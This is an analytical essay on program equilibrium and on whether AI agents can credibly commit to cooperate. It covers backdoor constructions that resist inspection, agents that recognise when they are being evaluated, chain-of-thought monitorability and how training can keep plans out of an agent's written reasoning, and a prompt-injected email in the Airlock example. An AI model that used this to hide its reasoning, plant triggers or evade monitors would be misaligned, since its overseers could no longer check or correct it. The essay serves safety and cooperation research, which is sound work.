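Suppose both owners submit this program with e = 0.05. A's program will probably run B's, which will probably run A's, and so on, but each program has a 5% chance of standing down at once, which ends the chain. The average chain is 1/e = 20 programs long. The last program stands down, the one that ran it does the same, and so on back to the start. Both sides therefore always stand down and get 49.

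Now suppose B's owner submits a program that always fights. A's program stands down with probability e, which gives B 71.15. The rest of the time it runs B's program, sees it fight and fights back, which gives B 25. On average, B gets

71.15e + 25(1 − e) = 25 + 46.15e.

This is less than 49 as long as e is below about 0.52. With e = 0.05, B gets only 27.31. Fighting only some of the time doesn't help B either, because each extra percentage point of fighting lowers B's expected payoff by the same amount.

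Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the repeated contest, a player gains nothing by cheating if the chance of another round is at least 48%, and the same threshold applies here to the chance of another simulation.

Unlike DupocBot, the simulating program loses a little against an opponent that always fights. A gets 25 − 22.15e, or 23.89 when e = 0.05, instead of the 25 it would get by always fighting. Lowering e to 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.22 but lengthens the chain, so two simulating programs need an average of 100 steps to reach an answer.

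The main advantage of simulation is that A's program can run B's without analyzing it, even if B's is a large neural network about which nobody could prove anything useful. But the method requires that B's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real contest. If it could, it would stand down in the simulation, fight in the real contest and get 71.15 almost every time. In the program game it can't, because it receives the same input in both cases.

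Owners don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld explained to Filan why a program that looks for proofs and one that simulates its opponent will stand down for each other. Suppose A's program stands down if it can prove "if I stand down, B will too", and B's program simulates A's. B's program either stands down without running the simulation or copies the decision A's program makes in it, so the statement is true and easy to prove. A's program therefore stands down, and so does B's.

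### More than two opponents

Oesterheld's program has problems when there are three or more players. With three bidders, each program would have to run two others, each of which would have to run two more. If e is below one half, the simulations tend to multiply faster than the coin flips can end them. A program that runs only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this growth, but if that opponent fights, the program can't determine whether the opponent started the fighting or was punishing the third player.

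Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program simulate a whole repeated game. The program first decides at random how many rounds have already taken place. It then runs all the programs to find out what each did in those rounds, controlling the random numbers it gives them so that each one runs as if it were in an earlier round. Finally, it responds to the full history, which shows which program stopped cooperating first. It stores the results for each round to avoid repeating simulations.

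How well this works depends on whether the programs all have access to the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with this access can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, the programs can't sustain some of these outcomes.

In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all are honest, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold while the others do nothing, he gets 14 and they get none. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but if only one does, the lawyer can't stop a thief.

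Suppose one pirate's program runs off three times in four. Each of the other two programs simulates it and hires a lawyer if the simulation shows it running off, which happens three-quarters of the time. But without shared random numbers, one often hires a lawyer when the other doesn't, and the thief averages 10.75. The other two have no response that would bring this down to 10, so the honest deal doesn't hold.

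A two-sided contest avoids this problem. An agent gains 22.15 by fighting, whatever its opponent does, and loses 46.15 if its opponent fights, whatever the agent itself does. Cooper and colleagues show that when payoffs add up in this way, their program can sustain any combination of independent strategies that gives both agents more than 25, without using shared random numbers.

### Many possible agreements

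Programs that can enforce a fair deal can also enforce an unfair one. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the contest, that minimum is 25.

Suppose A always stands down, while B fights 40% of the time and otherwise stands down. On average, A gets 30.54 and B gets 57.86. The owners can make this an equilibrium if each submits a program that follows this plan when the other program has the agreed text, and otherwise always fights. The terms favor B, but any other program would get A at most 25. B could fight up to 52% of the time before A would do better by refusing.

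Mutual fighting also remains an equilibrium. If A's program always fights, B's owner can do no better than submit one that always fights too. Reading code therefore makes peace possible but not certain. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, owners who use programs of their kind still face a bargaining problem over which one to choose.

No program does best against every opponent, so owners have no clearly best program to submit. For any program an owner chooses, somebody could write an opponent that stands down for every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues think such spiteful opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude them when defining a best program.

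Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria a population of programs might reach. They took eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and found 21 basic equilibria; the others are mixtures of these. The 21 fall into three groups. In one the programs always cooperate, in another they always defect, and in the third both cooperate 11 times in 18. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. The population ended up fully cooperative from every starting mix of programs they tried.

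This is encouraging, but the payoffs favored cooperation more than those in the contest do. Cheating a cooperative opponent gained a program half as much as mutual cooperation did, whereas in the contest it gains about 92% as much (22.15 compared with 24). Two companies that meet once over a contract also have no population to learn from.

### The cost of reading code

DupocBot's search, as written, is far too slow to use. Even with an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they found out what DupocBot does by proving theorems about it, without running it.

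Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they will stand down in a tiny fraction of a second. Their theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs try proofs, so owners could supply likely proofs in advance or use the better search methods of existing proof software. But the more freedom owners have to write their programs differently, the harder it is to guess which proof will be needed.

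No procedure can correctly predict what every possible opponent program will do, a limit that follows from Rice's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites this theorem and uses language models as approximate readers of code instead. DupocBot fights any opponent whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, even one that would have stood down. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it rewards owners for writing code that others can understand.

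People trying to write such programs for competitions have mostly resorted to much cruder methods. In a 2013 open tournament, programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse opponents failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the opponent's code and played at random. A follow-up tournament in 2014 gave programs a safe, built-in way to simulate each other.

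Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, from about 2014, many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and that the winner contained those words but defected. Filan entered a more recent tournament in which programs had to be short and finish quickly. Many entrants had their programs search the opponent's code for text that would mean "cooperate" if it stood alone. Filan thinks this was better than nothing for people who couldn't write anything cleverer. But the check is easy to fool, because a program can contain a line that it never runs.

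These contests show that an ordinary programmer's attempt to read hostile code can fall far short of a proof. But they were informal, and most of the theory of simulation came later, so they don't show that the newer programs would fail.

### What the code leaves out

B can learn from the code of A's program what that program would do in situations that never arise. For example, B's program can work out how A's would respond to an opponent that always fights, and so what A's would do without a deal. This partly establishes counterfactual trust.

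Barasz and colleagues use such a test in a program called PrudentBot. It stands down only if it can prove both that the opponent will stand down against it and that the opponent would fight a program that always fights. Two PrudentBots stand down for each other, as do PrudentBot and the original version of DupocBot. But PrudentBot fights an opponent that would have stood down anyway, so it gets 71.15 where DupocBot would get 49.

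PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof would fail, which requires stronger rules of proof than the opponent uses. Researchers still don't know whether PrudentBot can work with a limit on proof length. Oesterheld also doubts that attacking a harmless-looking program is always wise. The harmless program's owner may have chosen it at random from a set that also includes programs that check how an opponent treats the harmless one and fight any opponent that attacks it.

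Both tests cover only the program itself, so B must still account for A's copies and for the possibility that A's owner runs different code from what it handed over. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup.

Even a genuine, unchangeable program doesn't show what its owner would have done without the program game. Suppose A's owner has 25 to spend and knows of another contract that would bring it a profit of 40. Fighting B would bring only 25, so without a deal A's owner would have left B alone. B would then have spent 1, won for certain and made 99.

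A's owner has a reason to submit DupocBot once it learns that B's program reads code. B's program correctly finds that DupocBot would fight if B fought, so it stands down. Each side gets 49, and A's owner still has 24 to spend elsewhere. The threat is real, but A's owner made it only because B's program would read it, much as Kaufman's neighbour might plan an extra storey only to be paid not to build it. B's owner has lost 50 but can't tell from the code, because the other contract doesn't appear in it.

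## Does this still work when the agents are trained networks?

DupocBot is only a few lines long, and a reader can see from the code when it will stand down. Companies are more likely to use learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from hand-written rules. B's owner could hand over the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, along with the short program that runs them. Together these form a complete program, because they determine how likely the network is to give any answer to any input. But A's program needs to know whether B's agent will stand down, and nobody knows how to get a short proof of that from the weights.

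### Why weights give no short proof

The most direct way to prove what a network will do is to write out its arithmetic. A network that uses 100 billion weights per token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. If B's agent writes 50,000 tokens while working on the contract, a proof with one line per operation would have about 10¹⁶ lines. It would cover only one exact set of inputs, so changing a single word would require a new proof.

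A shorter proof needs a rule to reason from. For two DupocBots, that rule is the instruction in their code to stand down when they find a proof. B's owner may have trained a network that reliably stands down for cooperative opponents, but its weights contain no written rule from which to prove that it will.

An LLM agent's behavior also depends on more than its weights. It depends on the agent's instructions, the results its tools return and any notes it has saved. A proof about the weights alone would have to hold for every instruction, including an instruction to fight. A useful model does what its owner tells it, so no such proof can exist. So A would need a proof about B's whole system, including how it responds to tender documents that nobody has written yet.

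Oesterheld's simulating program needs no proof, but it works only if B's agent can't tell a simulation from the real contest. In a contest that lasts for weeks, a trained agent could notice that the dates are wrong or that the officials never reply.

### A partial view of the opponent

In practice, A might know which company's model B's agent runs on and how the agent behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory of program games to cover such partial knowledge. In their model, each owner chooses a program from a finite list that both owners know. A's program receives a signal instead of B's code. The signal gives the probability that B chose each program on the list. B's choice determines the signal, but several programs may produce the same signal.

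If every program produces a signal that identifies it exactly, this is the ordinary program game. If all programs produce the same signal, A's program learns nothing, and the owners face the original contest again.

DupocBot needs a new rule here because its opponent could be any of several programs, which leaves no single program to prove things about. For each program its opponent might be, the adapted version looks for a proof that this program would stand down if there were no uncertainty about which program it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof and stands down if the total reaches a fixed level, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution.

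Suppose A's program assigns 85% probability to agents that provably stand down and 15% to agents that fight. It fights if its caution is set to 0.9 but stands down if it is set to 0.8. If the probabilities are right, standing down gets A 42.08 on average, well above the 25 from mutual fighting. But A can now be exploited, which never happens to the original DupocBot. In 15% of cases A gets 2.85 and B gets 71.15.

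### A twin that passes every test

Suppose B's owner trains a second agent that gives A exactly the same signal as the honest one but fights in the real contest. Duclaux and colleagues call switching to such an agent an undetectable deviation. In their definition, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every signal it might receive and every action in the game, some program looks the same to the opponent as the original and takes that action on receiving that signal.

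They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those where nobody chooses at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The contest has only one Nash equilibrium, so both agents fight and get 25, as if they had never exchanged any information.

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both stand down, so that B gets 49. Because B has undetectable deviations, B's owner could submit a different program that fights on the signal B receives and leaves A's signal unchanged. A's program can respond only to its signal, so it would still stand down, and B's owner would get 71.15. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing its action alone, which leaves only Nash equilibria. Conversely, two programs that always fight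 are in equilibrium whatever the signals are, because neither responds to anything the other does.

Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result about employment. Extra information about a worker can improve the best contract only if it adds to what the employer already knows about the worker's actions. The same applies to A's knowledge of B's agent. Knowing the agent's brand, size or test scores doesn't help if an agent that fights could have the same ones.

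Even if A sees how B's agent responds to 1,000 test inputs, the agent can still do anything on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish the real contest from a test. They connect this with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise that they are being tested.

### How good a check has to be

The theorem assumes that twins are perfect. A real check would catch some of them and would also raise some false alarms. Suppose A's agent stands down unless the check flags B's agent. If the check flags an honest agent with probability f, B gets 49 − 46.15f from submitting one, because it loses 46.15 whenever A fights. If the check flags a hostile twin with probability d, B gets 71.15 − 46.15d from submitting that. Honesty is the better choice when

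46.15(d − f) > 22.15,

which means that d − f has to be more than 0.48.

Cryptographers call the difference d − f the advantage of a test. A check that flags 60% of hostile twins and 20% of honest agents has an advantage of 40 percentage points. That is slightly too low, because B would still get more with the twin (43.46) than with the honest agent (39.77). A check that flags half of all twins and never flags an honest agent is good enough, so A doesn't need to be certain about B's agent.

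Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on signals between the two extremes, using the same eight programs as in their work on full transparency. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, measuring it as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They used two kinds of signal, one that makes programs hard to tell apart if they behave alike and one that does so if their code looks alike.

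Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. (The match with the 0.48 above is a coincidence, since the payoffs and the measure are different.) With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. With a caution of 1, programs cooperated only under full transparency.

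Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Some of the underlying pairings depend on an unsolved question about proof length, and these figures assume that the short proofs don't exist. If they do exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

These results suggest that a partial view can be enough, especially for agents that accept some risk. But the owners in the experiments could choose only from a list of eight programs, and nobody had designed any of them to pass for another. B's owner can train an agent to do that. There is also no general proof that more transparency always helps. Duclaux and colleagues point out that more transparency lets programs detect more deviations but also changes what the programs do.

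They want to prevent cooperation, because they worry that AI agents meant to check each other might collude. They suggest limiting what such agents can learn about one another. The owners of A and B want their agents to cooperate, so they need signals that a hostile twin can't copy.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Whether A can tell a twin apart by reading its weights is partly a cryptographic question. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network. The network acts normally until its input contains a trigger, which only the person who planted the backdoor knows. B's owner could plant a backdoor that makes the agent fight, then put the trigger in a document the agent reads during the contest.

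In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes their three constructions. One works on any kind of model, but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The owner adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The inspector would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour.

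The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), which nearly all of modern cryptography also assumes. B's owner could make B fight or stand down depending on such a signature, and A's tests would never reveal the difference. If A can read the weights, however, this backdoor is easy to find because, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out, the signature check is plainly visible there.

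Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who sees every weight, but only in very simple models. One of these works on random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains a simple classifier on the results. The owner draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret direction. Moving any input slightly in that direction flips all the waves, which flips the classifier's answer. Finding the secret direction is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

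The remaining construction is for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few of the many coordinates.

Collins and colleagues built the random-features backdoor with two standard Python libraries, which showed that planting one takes no special cryptographic software. They found no sign of it in their statistical tests. But they did not reproduce the argument about lattices, and passing a few tests is much weaker evidence that a backdoor is undetectable than a proof would be.

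An LLM agent is very different from a network with one layer of random weights. The backdoor in the random-features construction also gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those made with the key (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

### Extensions to deep networks

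Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The owner has a secret vector that can be added to any input while hardly changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly that close.

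The backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether a network is tampered or honest. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, so finding such a pair wouldn't prove tampering. The backdoor becomes stronger and harder to detect the more the first layer compresses its input.

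A backdoor that makes different inputs look alike would be most useful in a monitor. If B's owner supplied the network that checks both sides' accounts, the owner could change its own records in a way the network would hardly detect.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) worked with image classifiers of the kinds people use, including vision transformers. Their attack adds a faint signal along a secret direction to some of a trained classifier's weights, then covers the signal with random noise. They proved that no efficient inspection of the weights can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one with only the noise added, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Under a mild condition, the noise alone doesn't change any of the classifier's answers, so a fair inspector should accept the noise-only version.

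Eggen and colleagues object to this comparison because ordinary training doesn't produce weights with that noise. This matters for a stand-down agreement because A and B could agree not to add noise to their weights. If A could also recognise the noise, the proof wouldn't protect B's owner.

Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detection methods on their backdoored classifiers. The methods had an average advantage of 0.12, far below the 0.48 that A needs. If A had no better way to check B's agent, B would still gain 16.62 by submitting the twin.

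Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two common types of image classifier, a ResNet and a vision transformer. A trained classifier already contains internal directions that separate one class of images from another. Their attack amplifies one of these directions, then finds a change to the image that pushes it along that direction. No standard defence they tried removed the backdoor without making the classifier useless. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical inspection can detect the backdoor.

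For language models, the theory is further from practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method, developed by other researchers, for planting undetectable backdoors in some networks and language models. It scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can work out how they function. The method is too inefficient to use, and even models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs. Nobody has proved that the kind of LLM agent companies use today can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who reads its weights.

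### Planted triggers and unplanned goals

These results may have little bearing on whether an AI agent can be trusted, because somebody has to plant the backdoors on purpose, and most of them make a classifier mislabel a picture. An agent that keeps fighting because training accidentally gave it a strong drive to win has no secret key, and nobody designed its weights to resist inspection. That drive might influence much of what the agent does, which could make it far easier to find than a backdoor that only a single input activates.

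This is a good reason not to conclude from the proofs that every hidden goal is undetectable. They show that a skilled and dishonest trainer can hide something in certain networks, but not how hard it is to find what ordinary training produces. The backdoor research gives little evidence about that difficulty.

The dismissal is less convincing for a stand-down agreement, because a dishonest trainer is what A has to worry about. B's owner controls the training and gains 22.15 if its agent passes inspection and then fights. A single decision to fight or stand down is also much more like labelling a picture than having a long-term goal.

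Eggen and colleagues argue that backdoor channels "need not be planted, only identified", since any network that separates classes has internal directions that an attacker can use. Their own attack still changes the weights, and a direction that separates cats from dogs isn't a goal. But B's owner also controls much of what its agent reads. If some odd input makes an honestly trained agent fight, the owner only needs to find it and supply it at the right moment. A could inspect the weights, correctly conclude that nobody had tampered with them, and still get 2.85.

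Choudhary and colleagues recommend putting less effort into detecting backdoors and more into disabling them without first finding them. That would suit A, which only needs B's agent not to fight. In their experiments, though, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in some cases but not in others.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text gives A another source of evidence. If B's agent is planning to fight, it may write down the plan. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should monitor this text for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

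OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning was substantially more effective than watching only its actions and final outputs in almost every setting studied.

A could use the reasoning text to answer two kinds of question, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) calls "process" and "influence". Process concerns the steps a model took or the topics it considered, such as whether B's agent worked on an objection to A's bid. Influence concerns why the model acted as it did. If B's agent stood down, A would like to know whether it did so because of the deal or because the money had run out. So the reasoning could in principle provide some counterfactual trust, which logs of actions can't.

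The evidence on whether this will last got worse during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and treated this as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's findings were less reassuring (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang et al., 2026).

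Wang and colleagues studied how much a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it does write. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more unwritten reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Later training, either by trial and error or on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

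The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

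*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

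OpenAI's own tests of Astra gave similar results. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to a passage quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to do more unwritten reasoning, and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring models' written reasoning.

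Part of the decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because training had penalised text that a monitor would flag. The reasoning of all three became easier to monitor.

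Both sides could agree to put their agents through such training, but A would be relying on B's owner to do it and not undo it. Most research on written reasoning looks at developers or public bodies trying to oversee a model, whereas B's owner has an interest in preventing oversight. It can train its agent to keep plans out of the text, as the monitor-trained model shows, or edit the text before passing it on. A written plan to fight would still be strong evidence that the agent intends to, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it doesn't, and is becoming weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

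### Looking inside, and watching the training

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing by examining its weights and internal activity. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help extend their work from small programs to language models, by identifying features of a model's computation that other agents can respond to. A would need a measurement that distinguishes an honest agent from a hostile twin with an advantage of more than 48 percentage points, not a full explanation of B's network.

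One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about it, such as whether its answer will be harmful. Bakker and Anwar found that their extra training also made probes better at predicting unsafe answers. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers poorly understand. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool works against an owner who trained the network to defeat it.

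For the networks that the backdoor proofs cover, no efficient method of reading the weights can detect the backdoor, however good interpretability becomes. But the proofs apply only to an inspector who has the weights and hasn't seen the trigger. They don't rule out detection by a monitor that watches the network's internal activity during the contest, when the trigger arrives and the agent starts fighting. Such a monitor would need access to B's agent while it runs, so it could also see B's bid.

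The two owners could also watch each other's training, which would guard directly against several of the planted backdoors. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the dishonest trainer uses the same data and procedure as an honest one, and differs only in how it generates the random numbers for the first layer. The owners could generate those numbers together. Each would choose a random string and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that neither could change its string later. They would then reveal the strings and combine them. As long as one owner chose at random, the result would be random, and the other couldn't hide anything in it.

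The attacks on image classifiers alter the weights after the main training ends. A witness who recorded a fingerprint of the weights at that point could detect the change by comparing that fingerprint with one of the weights B's owner later deploys. Eggen and colleagues' conjecture applies only when the inspector has no clean version of the network to compare against, and a witness would have one. The witness could be a person both sides trust, or perhaps a chip that reports which software it is running.

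Witnessed training is vulnerable through its data, because an owner can teach a network to respond to a trigger by adding examples that the witness would have to find among a vast amount of text. Even if the data is clean, the witness learns only how B's owner made the agent. If honest training happens to produce an agent that breaks its agreements, the training record will show nothing wrong, and A will have to discover the problem by testing the agent or examining its internals.

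Companies also seldom train a large model for a single contract. B's owner has probably adapted a model that another company trained months earlier, with no rival watching. A witness could observe the adaptation but would have to take the original model on trust. Witnessing the whole process would require the original developer to repeat the training and open its data and methods to outsiders, which would cost far more than the prize of 100.

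## Can an agent bind its actions without revealing its mind?

People make agreements without seeing each other's thoughts by signing contracts, leaving deposits and hiring go-betweens. These arrangements attach consequences to what someone does, whatever the reason. If the owners of A and B did the same, A might not need to know what B's network is computing.

### A fine for fighting

Suppose the owners sign a contract under which an agent that fights must pay the other side 25, and suppose for now that everyone can see who fights. The payoffs become:

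| Payoffs (A, B) | B fights | B stands down |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 25, 25 | 46.15, 27.85 |
| A stands down | 27.85, 46.15 | 49, 49 |

If B stands down, A gets 49 by standing down and 46.15 by fighting. If B fights, A gets 27.85 by standing down and 25 by fighting, because the two fines cancel out. So standing down is A's best choice whatever B does. As with a deposit, any fine above 22.15 is enough if every breach is detected.

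If the other side detects a breach only with probability p, the fine must exceed 22.15/p. If it detects one breach in ten, the fine must exceed about 222, more than twice the value of the prize.

These figures assume that an agent spends either 25 or 1. If it can choose any amount, its most profitable breach is to spend 9, which yields a payoff of 81. A fine of 25 would still leave it with 56, more than the 49 it gets by keeping the agreement. The fine must therefore exceed 32, or 320 if only one breach in ten is detected. Even a small breach is profitable, since spending 2 instead of 1 raises the agent's payoff from 49 to 64.67, and an opponent could easily miss the extra unit.

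Paying the fine to the other side protects an agent that keeps its word. That agent gets 27.85 against a cheat, more than the 25 it would get with no contract. But the payment also gives each side a reason to fabricate evidence against the other. The owners could remove that reason by sending fines to a charity, but then an agent that kept its word would get only 2.85 against a cheat.

### Deposits and go-betweens

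An owner may be unable to pay 222, or may refuse once it has won. The usual remedy is a deposit of the kind Ord proposes, which a third party holds from the start. An owner that keeps its word gets the deposit back. At an interest rate of 1% a month, tying up 222 for a month costs about 2.2, compared with the 24 each side gains from standing down.

The third party can also keep the deposit until well after the contest, which gives evidence more time to emerge. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, about deals between people and AI systems that may have hidden goals, similarly suggests holding the AI's payment in escrow until people can judge whether it cooperated.

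A mediator acts for the parties instead of just holding their money. Suppose it publishes this rule: if both owners hand over their bids, it spends 1 on behalf of each, and if only one does, it spends 25 on behalf of that owner. An owner that uses the mediator gets 49 if the other does too, and 25 if the other fights for itself. Using the mediator never leaves an owner worse off than fighting for itself. No one has to pay a fine, but both owners must trust the mediator, and each must trust that the other isn't also fighting separately.

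The two sides can get the same result with separate representatives. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one, and the lawyers then cooperate. Programs that read each other can cooperate by the same logic, but here each side only has to know which type of lawyer the other has hired.

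Promises that depend on each other can be impossible to keep. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid such contradictions by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, two sides can't both keep the promise "I will spend one unit less than you", but they can both keep "I will spend 1 if you have signed this same document".

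Two players who can make commitments of this kind can provably reach any pair of payoffs they could achieve jointly, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Commitment is voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without it.

Some of these payoffs require a lottery. In one of their games, two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if neither does. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. They can average 5 each only if a fair coin toss decides who gives way. Neither has to trust the other to toss the coin, because they can generate a random number together, as two owners could when training their networks.

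In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to agents that can commit to disclosing private information, depending on what the other has committed to. For instance, A could commit to revealing its true costs, but only to an opponent that has committed to do the same. They give conditions under which such agents waste nothing on conflict, without a mediator.

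All these results assume that the device follows its rule. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones could exist in practice. Unlike a lawyer, an LLM agent has no licence to lose, and fining its owner makes a breach expensive but does not prevent it.

### A proof for every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a way to make breaches impossible, at least for actions that pass through a system both sides trust. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

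The two sides first write a contract in a formal language. It lists the tools the agent may use, the clauses that must hold at all times, and the goal. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so the two sides choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's ratings as final. The family puts €300 in escrow as the agency's fee.

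The agent then runs inside an Airlock, a sealed environment that also holds the passport and the fee. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools.

With each request, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break a clause. The contract includes a model of each tool, which lists everything that could happen while the tool is running. The agent has to prove the following:

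*For every situation that fits what the agent can see and in which the clauses hold, the tool's model covers the request, and the clauses hold in every situation that the model says could follow.*

The proof therefore has to allow for facts hidden from the agent and for every answer an outside service might give. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the request. Otherwise it only returns an error message, and the agent can try again.

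Circumstances may change while the agent is working on its proof. The Airlock takes regular readings in the meantime, and the proof must remain valid for a stated number of them. If waiting any longer might break a clause, the Airlock ends the contract, even without a request.

In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. It asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the answer. Later, the agent gets an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and that request fails too. An attempt to collect the €300 before the consulate has granted the visa also fails.

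Once the family has its bookings and visa, the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

### How each side knows what is running

Both sides must know that the machine is running the real Airlock, which they check through remote attestation. The machine's processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the published Airlock program, which it can read. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that anyone can then host the machine, since the parties check the software rather than who runs it.

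Remote attestation could also fill a gap in program equilibrium by showing that A's owner is running the code it handed over. It would be less useful for a neural network, because B's owner could confirm that the weights are the ones it inspected, but those weights could still contain hidden behaviour. The Airlock is easier to trust because people wrote its rules and others can read them.

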